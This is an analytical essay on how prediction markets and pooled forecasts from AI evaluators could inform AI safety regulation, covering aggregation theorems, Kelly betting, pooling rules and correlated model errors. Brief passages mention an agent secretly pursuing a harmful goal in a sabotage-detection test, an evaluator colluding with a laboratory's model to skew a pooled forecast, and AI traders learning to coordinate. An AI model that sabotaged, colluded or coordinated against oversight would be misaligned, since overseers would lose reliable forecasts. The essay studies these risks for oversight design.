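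The proof starts by supposing that trading has stopped at a price between $0 and $1. By then, according to an older theorem about common knowledge, all the traders agree with the price, so no trader's own bit changes how likely she thinks the contract is to pay, given the public evidence. Among the combinations of bits that nobody has ruled out, each trader's bit is therefore as likely to be 1 when the contract pays as when it doesn't, and the weighted total has the same average in both cases. But that is impossible, because the total is at least *t* whenever the contract pays and below *t* whenever it doesn't. Trading can therefore stop only at $0 or $1.

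If a payoff does not have the weighted threshold form, the market fails for at least one prior. With two bits, the four combinations are the corners of a square, and a payoff has this form if and only if a straight line can separate the corners where the contract pays from the others. The "exactly one" contract pays at two opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. The same test works with more bits, using a plane or hyperplane instead of a line. Of the 16 possible payoffs on two bits, 14 have the form. With three bits, 104 of 256 do, and with four bits only 1,882 of 65,536 do, though the contracts people would want to trade are not a random sample of these payoffs.

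Reliable contracts take at most *n* rounds of trading, where *n* is the number of unknown bits. Whenever the traders learn something from a price, they gain a new linear equation in those bits, and *n* independent equations are enough to solve for all of them. Some contracts need at least *n*/2 rounds in the worst case. In Feigenbaum and colleagues' example, the traders hold the digits of two binary numbers, and the contract pays if adding the numbers produces a carry from the leading digits. With a carefully chosen prior, each round may reveal only one more pair of digits.

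### Two safe settings that make a dangerous pair

The "exactly one" contract has a counterpart in AI safety. Suppose a laboratory has old and new versions of both a model and the filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the filter fails when exactly one of the two is new. Alice knows which model is running and Bob knows which filter is, and neither fact is alarming by itself. If all four combinations are equally likely, a contract on whether the filter will fail its next test will trade at 50 cents whether or not the versions match.

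This price is useless to a regulator. A trigger below 50% would stop the laboratory even when the versions matched, and a trigger above 50% would never stop it. Yet the price is perfectly calibrated, like the rain forecast that never changes, and the regulator couldn't tell from its Brier score whether anyone could have forecast better. Someone who asked Alice and Bob what they had installed would immediately know whether the versions matched.

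The failure can also disappear with a small change in the bits' probabilities. Ueda (2020) proved in *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market* that the market reaches the correct price for this contract if the bits are independent and each has the same probability of being 1, other than exactly 50%. If that probability is 60%, Alice and Bob each bid 40 cents with a 1 and 60 cents with a 0. A first price of 40 cents means two 1s, 60 cents means two 0s, and 50 cents means one of each, so the second price is correct.

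But traders may have to read the price very precisely. If the probability were 50.1%, the three possible prices would be 49.9, 50 and 50.1 cents. Ueda's result also covers larger versions, in which the contract pays if an odd number of bits are 1. With ten traders and a probability of 60%, each bid would differ from 50 cents by less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, and the slightest noise in a real market would hide that difference. Feigenbaum and colleagues assumed that traders see the exact price and that nothing else disturbs it, and they left noisy prices as an open problem.

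A more practical solution is to add contracts. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, describe a market on a presidential candidate with two traders. An Iowan knows whether the candidate will win the Iowa caucus, and an analyst in Washington knows whether the national result will match Iowa's. If the only contract is on the presidency, the price can stay at 50 cents. With a second contract on Iowa, the Iowan trades on what she knows, and the analyst sees the Iowa price move and corrects the price on the presidency.

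A laboratory could likewise run a contract on which filter is in use, but the organizer would think of this only if they already suspected that the filter's version mattered. Chen and colleagues proved that an organizer who wants a guarantee that holds whatever the traders know may need an impractical number of contracts, even to forecast a single event. If the organizer knows what kind of fact each trader has, one well-designed contract can be enough.

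Abaluck's evaluators would largely avoid this problem because each can read both teams' files. The problem could return if an agency divided a laboratory's files among several evaluators and pooled only their forecasts.

### Traders who hold back

Feigenbaum and colleagues assumed that traders bid honestly and treat every round as if it were the last, but didn't claim that rational people would behave this way. They also made everyone trade in every round. Otherwise, perfectly rational traders who care only about expected profit would refuse to bet with one another, because an offer to sell is a sign that the seller knows something. In practice, a sponsor can overcome this reluctance by putting money into the market.

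Their assumption of a common prior is less restrictive than it looks, because people can still disagree when they have seen different things. In a 2002 draft of the paper, Feigenbaum and colleagues argued that differences in information could represent nearly any disagreement that economists might attribute to different priors. This is convenient for modeling, but traders also have to know the prior to interpret one another's bids. In the 2022 tournament on extinction, the nearly eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters may have come from different evidence or from different starting assumptions. A trader who couldn't tell which would not know what to learn from the other side's bids.

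Traders who plan ahead may withhold what they know. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies a market in which traders take turns changing a public forecast, and each earns the amount by which her change improves the forecast's score. A trader who gets only one turn does best by reporting honestly. But if Alice moves first and third and Bob moves second, Alice may gain by staying silent on her first turn, or even by making a forecast she knows is false, and then correcting Bob's forecast on her second.

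The "exactly one" contract shows how much Alice might gain by withholding her bit. Suppose again that each bit has a 60% chance of being 1, so the forecast starts at 48%, and that the organizer pays $1,000 times the reduction in the Brier score. If Alice honestly moves the forecast to 40% or 60%, Bob can work out her bit and move the forecast to 0% or 100%. She can expect to earn $9.60 and he can expect $240. If she leaves it at 48%, Bob honestly moves it to 40% or 60%, which reveals his bit. Alice can then move it to 0% or 100% and expect to earn the $240 herself.

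Alice's and Bob's facts are what economists call informational complements, which are worth more together than separately. Anunrojwong and colleagues recount earlier research finding that, with complements, the first trader reveals nothing on her first turn. With informational substitutes, such as two readings of the same instrument, each fact makes the other less valuable, so she hurries to reveal hers first.

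Traders who withhold information may not keep it out of the price forever. Chen and colleagues report a theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky about strategic traders who take turns trading indefinitely. In equilibrium, the price eventually reflects everything they know if the contract meets a condition called separability, which plays the same role as the weighted threshold does for honest traders. But economists have not shown that such an equilibrium always exists, and the price may adjust too late for a regulator who wants an early warning. For example, an employee who knows half of an alarming story could have a financial reason to wait until a colleague has traded on the other half.

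### When nobody has worked out the implications

A price can also fall short when everybody has the facts but nobody has worked out what they imply. In *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, Maymin (2010) tried to connect this problem to the famous computer science question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists think that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that checking a solution is sometimes much easier than finding one.

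Maymin uses a weak definition of market efficiency, under which past prices contain no pattern that traders could still profit from. Suppose a trader uses a stock's last three movements, each up or down, to decide whether to buy it or stay out. There are eight possible patterns, and so 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 strategies. For a single stock, she can easily find the best strategy by checking each pattern separately and buying after those that have tended to precede gains. With many stocks and a limited budget, though, she has to find the best combination of purchases she can afford. This is the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. It is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Maymin concludes that unless P = NP, unexploited patterns will accumulate as price records grow.

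Maymin also argues in the other direction, describing how an efficient market could solve a hard logic puzzle. The puzzle asks whether several statements, such as "A or B or not C", can all be true at once. A trader turns each statement into an order. The example becomes an order to buy stock A, buy stock B or sell stock C, and the exchange cancels the other two parts as soon as it fills one. Maymin argues that if there is a profitable way to fill all the orders, an efficient market will find it, and the completed trades will show the solution.

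Neither half of this argument is convincing. In the first half, the number of strategies grows so quickly because Maymin lets traders look further back as the record lengthens, for example over a twentieth of it. With 1,000 daily prices, that means 50-day patterns, of which there are more than a quadrillion. Nearly every pattern in the record would have occurred only once, so traders would have no good reason to expect it to repeat. The second half relies on orders across three stocks, which exchanges did not offer, as Maymin acknowledges. The scheme also lets the market buy B to satisfy one statement and sell B to satisfy another, which would make B both true and false.

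Many economists would also say that a market is efficient enough if traders search until further searching costs more than it earns. Maymin answers that graduate students and hobbyists will search for free. But if all the world's computers can't finish the search, as he argues, unpaid searchers won't either. He illustrates his theory with the returns to buying recent winners and selling recent losers, which rose from −6.56% in 1927–1940 to 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, as the quantity of stock data grew. This is weak evidence, because the three periods differed in many other ways.

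Maymin's later paper, *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026), argues that firms often fail to collude because they can't tell a cheating partner from a change in demand, and that AI will make prices both better informed and more collusive. One study he cites is evidence against this pairing, since its AI traders learned to coordinate and made prices less efficient. He also concedes that the theory needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. He warns that firms that can observe one another closely can also police a secret agreement more easily. This warning is more useful here, because the same might be true of AI forecasters that can see one another's forecasts.

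The part of the original argument that survives doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. Prices can leave out the implications of public facts if working them out costs more than traders would earn. A laboratory could publish its code, and the market price could still fail to reflect a dangerous flaw in it.

### Markets full of random traders

Even a price that reflects everything the traders know may reveal little about how they think. The economists Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder came across evidence of this while teaching a course on computerized trading. Sunder (2023) recounts in *The importance of structural rationality* how their students, mostly MBA candidates, traded an imaginary good in a market with six buyers and six sellers. Each seller knew only her own costs, and each buyer knew only what the good was worth to him. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can announce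 prices at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. Economic theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and the students' trades soon settled in the low $80s.

The students then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with one another or with how the students had traded by hand, but their prices also settled in the predicted range, though with more volatility. When the students asked for a program to compete against, Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of strategy. As a seller, it asks for a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bids a random price between zero and its value. These "zero-intelligence" traders have no memory, do not learn and do not try to maximize their profits.

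Twelve copies of this program achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for one. Their published 1993 experiment compared people with random traders under five patterns of supply and demand. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that random traders who could not make a loss again came close to 99%, while those who could bid anything from 1 to 200 achieved less than 90%.

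A simpler auction helps explain the result. Suppose a seller has one item that costs her nothing, one buyer values it at $100 and another at $50. Each buyer bids a random amount up to his value, and the higher bid wins. The $50 buyer wins a quarter of the time, and each time $50 of the possible gain is lost, so the average loss is $12.50. If his value were $10, each win would lose $90, but he would win only 5% of the time. If it were $90, he would win 45% of the time, but each win would lose only $10. In both cases the average loss is $4.50. Because the higher bid wins, the mistakes that lose the most money happen least often, even though the buyers bid at random.

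Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that Gode and Sunder gave the market too much credit. Prices in the random market did not really converge. Within a typical trading period their standard deviation was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in the market with human traders. Gode and Sunder had also described the ban on losses as discipline that the market imposes, but no exchange could enforce it, because exchanges have no record of what a good is worth to each buyer. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the ban is rational behavior built into the traders. They are right, so the traders' intelligence was not quite zero, though a trader who only avoids losses is still very far from clever.

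A regulator who sees a market perform well therefore can't conclude that its traders reason well. Karim Jamal and Sunder extended the experiment to assets of uncertain value, which are closer to prediction market contracts. Some of their artificial traders updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, while others used rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. Sunder reports that the markets reached the same equilibrium with either kind of trader.

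This finding challenges one premise of the argument against delegation, that forecasters' methods determine where the pooled number errs. If very different methods lead to the same price, knowing which one the traders used won't help anyone find the price's mistakes. The auction's rules may matter more, and a regulator can publish those. But buyers in the original experiment knew exactly what the good was worth to them. Forecasters of a disaster can all make the same mistake, and the auction price would reflect it.

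### Missing evidence, unreadable prices and hidden methods

People who complain that a price is opaque may mean that it leaves out something the traders know, that it contains information outsiders can't extract, or that it doesn't show how the traders arrived at it. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the others.

The contract on mismatched versions does not reveal what the traders know. Each trader in that market understands exactly how the others reason, so publishing their methods would change nothing. A regulator would have to obtain the evidence itself, by asking Alice and Bob or by adding a contract.

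With a slightly uneven prior, the price reflects the traders' evidence, but an outsider may be unable to infer that evidence from it. If each bit has a 60% chance of being 1, a first price of 40 cents on the "exactly one" contract means that both bits are 1. If each has a 40% chance, the same price means that both are 0. An outsider who doesn't know the traders' prior can't tell these cases apart, although the traders can. Publishing the prior would help here, without requiring anyone to disclose private evidence.

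Traders' methods can stay hidden even when the price is correct and public. When the "at least one" contract reaches $1, an outsider knows that it will pay, but not whether the traders used careful inference or a rule of thumb that happened to work. The method matters once circumstances change, because some methods, such as starting from a base rate, make forecasters slow to react to a new capability. To anticipate such a failure, an overseer would need the traders' reasons as well as their prices, and some designers have tried to build markets that elicit both.

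## How markets and ensembles decide whose forecast counts

When forecasters disagree, anyone who combines their forecasts must decide how much influence each one gets. In a market, a rich trader can move the price further than a poor one, though nobody sets their influence directly. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) works out how much further, and how traders gain and lose influence as they win and lose bets. The result assumes that all traders follow the same rule for sizing bets.

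### Betting by the Kelly rule

A trader who thinks a contract is too cheap has to decide how many to buy. Betting all her money gives the highest expected profit, but a single loss would ruin her. Under the Kelly rule, she instead maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. Over a long enough series of bets, this is almost certain to leave her richer than any other rule.

Suppose she has wealth *w*, believes the event has probability *p*, and can buy or sell contracts at a price *m*. If she buys *q* contracts, she will have *w* + (1 − *m*)*q* if the event happens and *w* − *mq* if it doesn't. The expected logarithm of her wealth is highest when

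*q* = *w*(*p* − *m*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

where a negative *q* means that she sells. Every contract that one trader buys is one that another trader sells, so everyone's *q* must add up to zero. All traders face the same *m*, so *w*(*p* − *m*) must also add up to zero across traders. That happens only when *m* equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

In a market with two traders, a contract pays $1 if a certain kind of disaster happens this year. Amir has $80 and believes the chance is 10%. Beth has $20 and believes it is 60%. The price is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, or 20 cents. At that price, Beth spends half her money on 50 contracts, and Amir sells them to her, risking half of his. If both of them believed 20%, the price would also be 20 cents, but nobody would trade. A regulator could tell the two cases apart only by whether trades took place.

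If the year passes without a disaster, Amir keeps Beth's $10. Neither has changed their mind, but the same contract for the following year now costs 15 cents because Beth has less money to bet.

| Years without a disaster | Amir's money | Beth's money | Price of next year's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80.00 | $20.00 | 20.0 cents |
| 1 | $90.00 | $10.00 | 15.0 cents |
| 2 | $95.29 | $4.71 | 12.4 cents |
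| 3 | $97.85 | $2.15 | 11.1 cents |

These transfers follow Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose an observer is initially 80% sure that Amir's figure is right and 20% sure that Beth's is. After a quiet year, she multiplies each probability by the chance that Amir or Beth gave to a quiet year, to get 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 90% and 10%, the same as Amir's and Beth's new shares of the money. If the disaster had happened in the first year, Beth would have had $60 afterward and the price would have risen to 40 cents.

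Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 such traders, whose fixed beliefs about an event's probability ranged from 0 to 1. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, traders who put its probability at about two-thirds held the most money. The price closely followed the observed frequency, although no trader's belief had changed.

They also proved that, for any sequence of events, the total loss of the market's prices exceeds that of the best trader by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's initial share of the money. The loss is logarithmic, meaning −ln of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. For Beth the bound is ln 5, or about 1.6. That is almost nothing when spread over a thousand forecasts but a lot for one disaster, since a price of 12% would stay within the bound even though Beth had said 60%.

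### Whether a quiet year should discredit a warning

If the risk was the same every year, Beth lost her influence for a good reason. Three quiet years in a row had a 6% chance by her figure and a 73% chance by Amir's.

Under the same arithmetic, people who warn of rare events lose money much more slowly. Suppose Beth had said 5% and Amir 1%. After ten quiet years, which are likely on either view, her share of the money would have fallen only from 20% to 14%. A disaster in the first year would have raised it to 56%. With Kelly betting, then, people can warn about something that usually fails to happen without losing money quickly, as long as they call it possible rather than likely.

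But the calculation assumes the odds are the same every year. Quiet years with models that could not help anyone make a pathogen are poor evidence about a model that can. Someone who began warning too early will have lost most of her money by the time she is right. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes an economy with this problem, in which people die and are replaced by newcomers. Accurate newcomers don't live long enough to profit from their better beliefs, so the price depends on "rich people who were right in the past".

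A trader who got rich by predicting the release dates of AI models also has more influence on a disaster contract, whether or not she knows any biology. Traders who bet on a disaster lose money each time a contract expires without one, but those who are right can be paid only after the disaster happens.

Cautious traders also count for less. Many people who use the Kelly rule stake only a fixed fraction of the amount it recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that such a trader bets like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between the trader's and the market's. If Beth staked a quarter of the Kelly amount and Amir staked all of it, her $20 would count as $5, and the first price would be 13 cents instead of 20. This discount makes sense if Beth is unsure of her evidence, but she may just dislike gambling.

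In a simulation in which all 100 traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, money stayed more evenly spread. The price behaved as if each event lost 4% of its weight every round, so an event from 17 rounds earlier counted about half as much as the latest. This weighting would help if the risk were changing, but it also kept the price fluctuating when the true chance was constant.

### Five forecasts and four answers

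An agency that collects forecasts directly, as Abaluck's would, can choose its own pooling rule. Suppose five evaluators put the probability of a disaster at 2%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40%, and a pause begins when the pooled forecast reaches 5%.

| Pooling rule | Pooled forecast | Does a 5% trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.3% | No |
| Mean | 9.8% | Yes |
| Maximum | 40% | Yes |

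(The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the five odds, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability.) As with AIRO's four forecasts, the pooling rule alone determines whether the trigger fires.

The median would still be 2% if the highest forecast were 99%. Using the median protects the laboratory from a single faulty evaluator, but an evaluator who alone noticed a crucial file could not stop the laboratory. Under the maximum, any one evaluator can stop it. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 23%.

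Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that some researchers regard the geometric mean of odds as the correct way to pool forecasts when forecasters are well calibrated and judge independently. But a single forecast very close to zero can sharply lower the result. If one of the evaluators who said 2% said 0.01% instead, the pooled forecast would fall from 4.3% to 1.5%, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 9.8% to 9.4%. Under this rule, a single evaluator that colluded with a laboratory's model could therefore badly distort the pooled forecast.

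Whichever pooling rule the agency prefers, it can publish the rule in one line, such as "The headline forecast is the mean of the evaluators' forecasts." Anyone with the individual forecasts can then check the result, which makes the pooling rule the easiest part of the decision procedure to make transparent.

A market's organizers can't publish such a line, because the rule depends on the traders. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies how traders' attitudes to risk affect the price a market settles on. Kelly traders, who bet more as they get richer, produce a wealth-weighted mean of their beliefs. Traders whose willingness to gamble doesn't depend on their wealth produce a geometric mean. The paper also cites an earlier result that traders who don't mind risk but have limited budgets produce the median. With five equally rich traders who hold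 the beliefs in the table, the price might therefore settle near 9.8%, 4.3% or 2%, and someone who saw only the price would not know which kind of average it was.

### Rules that a computer learns

An agency might also let a computer find the best pooling rule from past forecasts. Douven asked 15 language models without web access for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He trained two programs on 160 older questions to combine the 15 probabilities, then tested them on 94 questions whose answers became known only after the language models' training had ended.

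The mean of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343. A small neural network scored 0.264, and logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, scored 0.241. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so only logistic regression beat this, and only slightly. The two learned rules ranked true statements above false ones more often than the mean did, so their better scores didn't come only from keeping forecasts closer to 50%.

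Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so when one of those nine gave an event a higher probability, the pooled forecast went down. This can make statistical sense, because a model with a peculiar bias helps correct the others. But a regulator who used such a rule would have to tell the public that an evaluator had raised its estimate of the probability of a disaster and that the official estimate had fallen as a result. Even if the regulator published all 15 weights, it could have trouble defending them.

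Douven then searched for a simple formula that would imitate the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracted the forecast of Anthropic's Claude Haiku from that of Google's Gemini Pro and put the difference through a standard S-shaped function. It scored 0.243, nearly as well as logistic regression. But the difference between two probabilities is always between −1 and 1, so this formula never gives an answer below 27% or above 73%. It did well on questions that were close to even but would be useless for a disaster with a true probability of 1%.

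Minor technical steps can cause similar trouble. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) averages several models' forecasts, then raises any result below 5% to 5% and lowers any result above 95% to 95%. These limits avoid the infinite penalty that the paper's scoring method gives to a 0% forecast for something that happens. They hardly matter for questions about politics and business. But if an agency used the same software and required laboratories to pause whenever the forecast risk reached 5%, every laboratory would have to pause at once, because the software never gives a forecast below 5%.

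### When forecasters make the same mistake

Averaging helps because some forecasters err upwards and others downwards. For squared error, this is an exact identity, which Aitchison and colleagues use to explain their results:

error of the mean forecast = average error of the forecasters − spread of their forecasts

The spread here is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean, which is about 0.023 for the five forecasts above. If no disaster happens, the forecasters' average squared error is 0.032 and the mean's is 0.010. If one does happen, the errors are 0.836 and 0.814. The mean's error is lower than the forecasters' average by the same amount either way, though the best forecaster can still beat the mean. Douven warns against concluding that a more varied group must be more accurate, since adding people with wilder opinions also raises the average error.

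What matters is whether the forecasters go wrong on the same questions. Suppose that each of *n* forecasters makes errors of the same typical size and that each pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

forecasters whose errors are unrelated. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which here is about 1.7.

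Averaging repeated forecasts from the same AI system removes only its random variation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of a system built on GPT-5.1 with web search improved its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142.

Different models also share many errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, at which three people would be equivalent to about two. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

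The 0.77 figure overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are perfectly correlated because both forecasts are compared with the same toss, even though neither forecaster has made a mistake. But this effect can't explain the models' shared lean towards "yes". These were also older models.

Tests with definite right answers avoid the problem of chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*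 (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the answer given by most of 100 people as correct. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, although nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings that most people did not share. Still, a regulator who sees five evaluators agree that a model is safe should not count this as five independent opinions.

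A group can give the wrong answer even when one of its members has the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote was wrong when most of the others chose the same plausible wrong answer.

A market doesn't fix this. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI traders started with $100 each and kept their winnings over 50 questions, so accurate traders gained influence. The ten were all right or all wrong much more often than independent traders would have been. Moving money between traders makes little difference if they believe the same thing.

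Similar forecasts aren't always a bad sign, though. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 World Cup matches, and their probabilities correlated at 0.94. Averaging them improved the Brier score by less than 0.005. Yet the best model did as well as the bookmakers, so the models may have agreed largely because they had all used all the available information.

### Letting models bet or talk

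Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, try to improve the combined forecast of a group of models by letting each model influence its own weight. They ask each model for a forecast and a wager, and use the wagers as weights. If a model wagers *w* and its score is *a* points better than a baseline computed from the other models' forecasts, it receives *wa* − *cw*², where *c* is a constant that the designer sets.

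With *c* = 1, a model that expects to beat the others by 0.2 does best to wager 0.1. One that expects to beat them by 0.1 should wager 0.05, and one that expects to do worse should wager nothing. The baseline doesn't depend on a model's own forecast, so the model also does best by forecasting honestly. An older version of this scheme gave participants an incentive to wager either nothing or the maximum, so the wagers were a poor measure of how much each participant knew.

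Luo and colleagues tested the method with four small models on four sets of questions about medicine, science and general knowledge, and on an artificial forecasting task. In one experiment, they gave a relevant medical abstract to only one of several copies of the same model. The artificial task was harder because the extra information often made the informed model less confident, so a rule that trusted the most confident model would have picked the wrong one. The method performed about as well as others that require access to every model's internal workings.

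It has two drawbacks for oversight. First, each wager comes from a small neural network that reads the model's internal state, so it is hard to explain why one evaluator counted four times as much as another, even though the formula is public. Second, the networks learn from payouts, which require outcomes, so an evaluator's wager on a biological disaster would reflect what it had learned from questions on other topics.

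Discussion is more promising in that it leaves a transcript. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. Each model first answered alone, then the group exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. The models forecast 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 World Cup. For 31 of these 44 events, the average of the forecasts agreed by four groups of models was more accurate than the average of 12 separate forecasts.

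The groups' accuracy also did not differ significantly from that of Polymarket prices, although the models could not search for news and their training had ended before the draw. Forty-four events are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the favorite won 35 of them. Google's model by itself did better than the groups, but it had been the weakest of the three at reviewing scientific papers and spotting sabotage by an AI agent, so nobody could have known beforehand to rely on it.

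The sabotage test is closer to an evaluator's job. The models read records of 25 tasks in which an agent secretly pursued a harmful goal, and rated how suspicious its behavior was. Discussion improved the groups' ratings in 19 of these cases and caused no false alarms in 25 harmless ones.

Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing by talking, at least in the two tasks where Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tried this. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) describes a similar test with larger models, in which groups of three forecast 202 questions, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that discussion improves accuracy between different models but not between copies. It adds that giving each model different evidence keeps them from simply following one another. That would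 be risky if the models then reported only numbers, as Alice and Bob did in the market on mismatched versions, but they can avoid the problem by sharing what they have read.

Discussion also has a drawback, because afterward a regulator can't learn anything from the fact that the evaluators agree. When the models in the sabotage test answered again in private, 417 of 447 ratings were identical to what their group had agreed. An agency that wanted both the benefit of discussion and a record of dissent would have to save each evaluator's forecast from before the discussion. Messages in these experiments averaged seven words, too few to explain much.

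### Whether evaluators of different origin would help

Abaluck wants evaluators to have different origins as a guard against collusion, but the evidence suggests that this does little to keep them from making the same mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the multiple-choice questions, having the same developer raised the rate at which two models shared a wrong answer by about 2 percentage points. The rate rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An agency that picked the best model from each leading company would therefore lose more independence through the models' accuracy than it gained through their different origins. Part of the accuracy effect may come from errors in the answer key, because accurate models would tend to give the same answer to those questions.

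Labels can also be a poor guide to how independent two models are. Two of the models in that comparison, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Even unrelated models learn from much of the same text, including people's published forecasts.

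Origin also matters when the evaluator resembles the model it is judging. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark one another's answers without an answer key, and found that they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. In one case, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. An evaluator that makes the same mistakes as a laboratory's models may therefore fail to notice them.

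An agency could choose evaluators by measuring which ones err together, rather than relying on their origin. Aitchison and colleagues did this with five models and 113 questions, scoring every permitted way to divide five forecasts among the models. The best team used four different models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate of the five, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues picked the team and scored it on the same questions, so the exact advantage might not hold on other questions.

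The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected COVID-19 forecasts from dozens of teams. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found a cluster of 14 models in this collection whose errors had an average correlation of 0.86. A mean or median that weights each model equally counts their shared approach 14 times, only because it is popular.

People and markets may add more independence than another model would. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of models' errors and the size of prediction markets' errors on the same questions. The model whose errors were least like the market's did badly on the most uncertain questions, so an agency can't choose a model for its independence alone. But human forecasters could lose their independence by consulting AI. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT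 launched and found no clear sign of it, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

However, measuring correlations requires questions with known answers. An agency can find out that two evaluators tend to be wrong together on release dates and benchmark results, and correct for it without knowing why. It can't do the same for disasters, because there are no outcomes to compare with the forecasts. To judge whether five low forecasts of a biological disaster all rest on the same mistaken assumption, the agency would have to find out what each evaluator assumed.

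## What is lost when conclusions are pooled without reasons

Asking evaluators for their reasons can expose a shared mistake. It may also change the pooled forecast, because a group can reach a different conclusion when it combines its members' reasons than when it combines only their conclusions. In the 1980s, legal scholars described how this problem arises in courts with several judges.

### Three judges and two questions

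List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law he is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and otherwise not. The three judges disagree:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
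| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the two underlying questions and apply the law to the results. Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

The gap is even wider in the second example, where three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each accepts two of these premises and rejects the third, and no two reject the same one. All three therefore vote against the plan, although a two-to-one majority accepts each premise.

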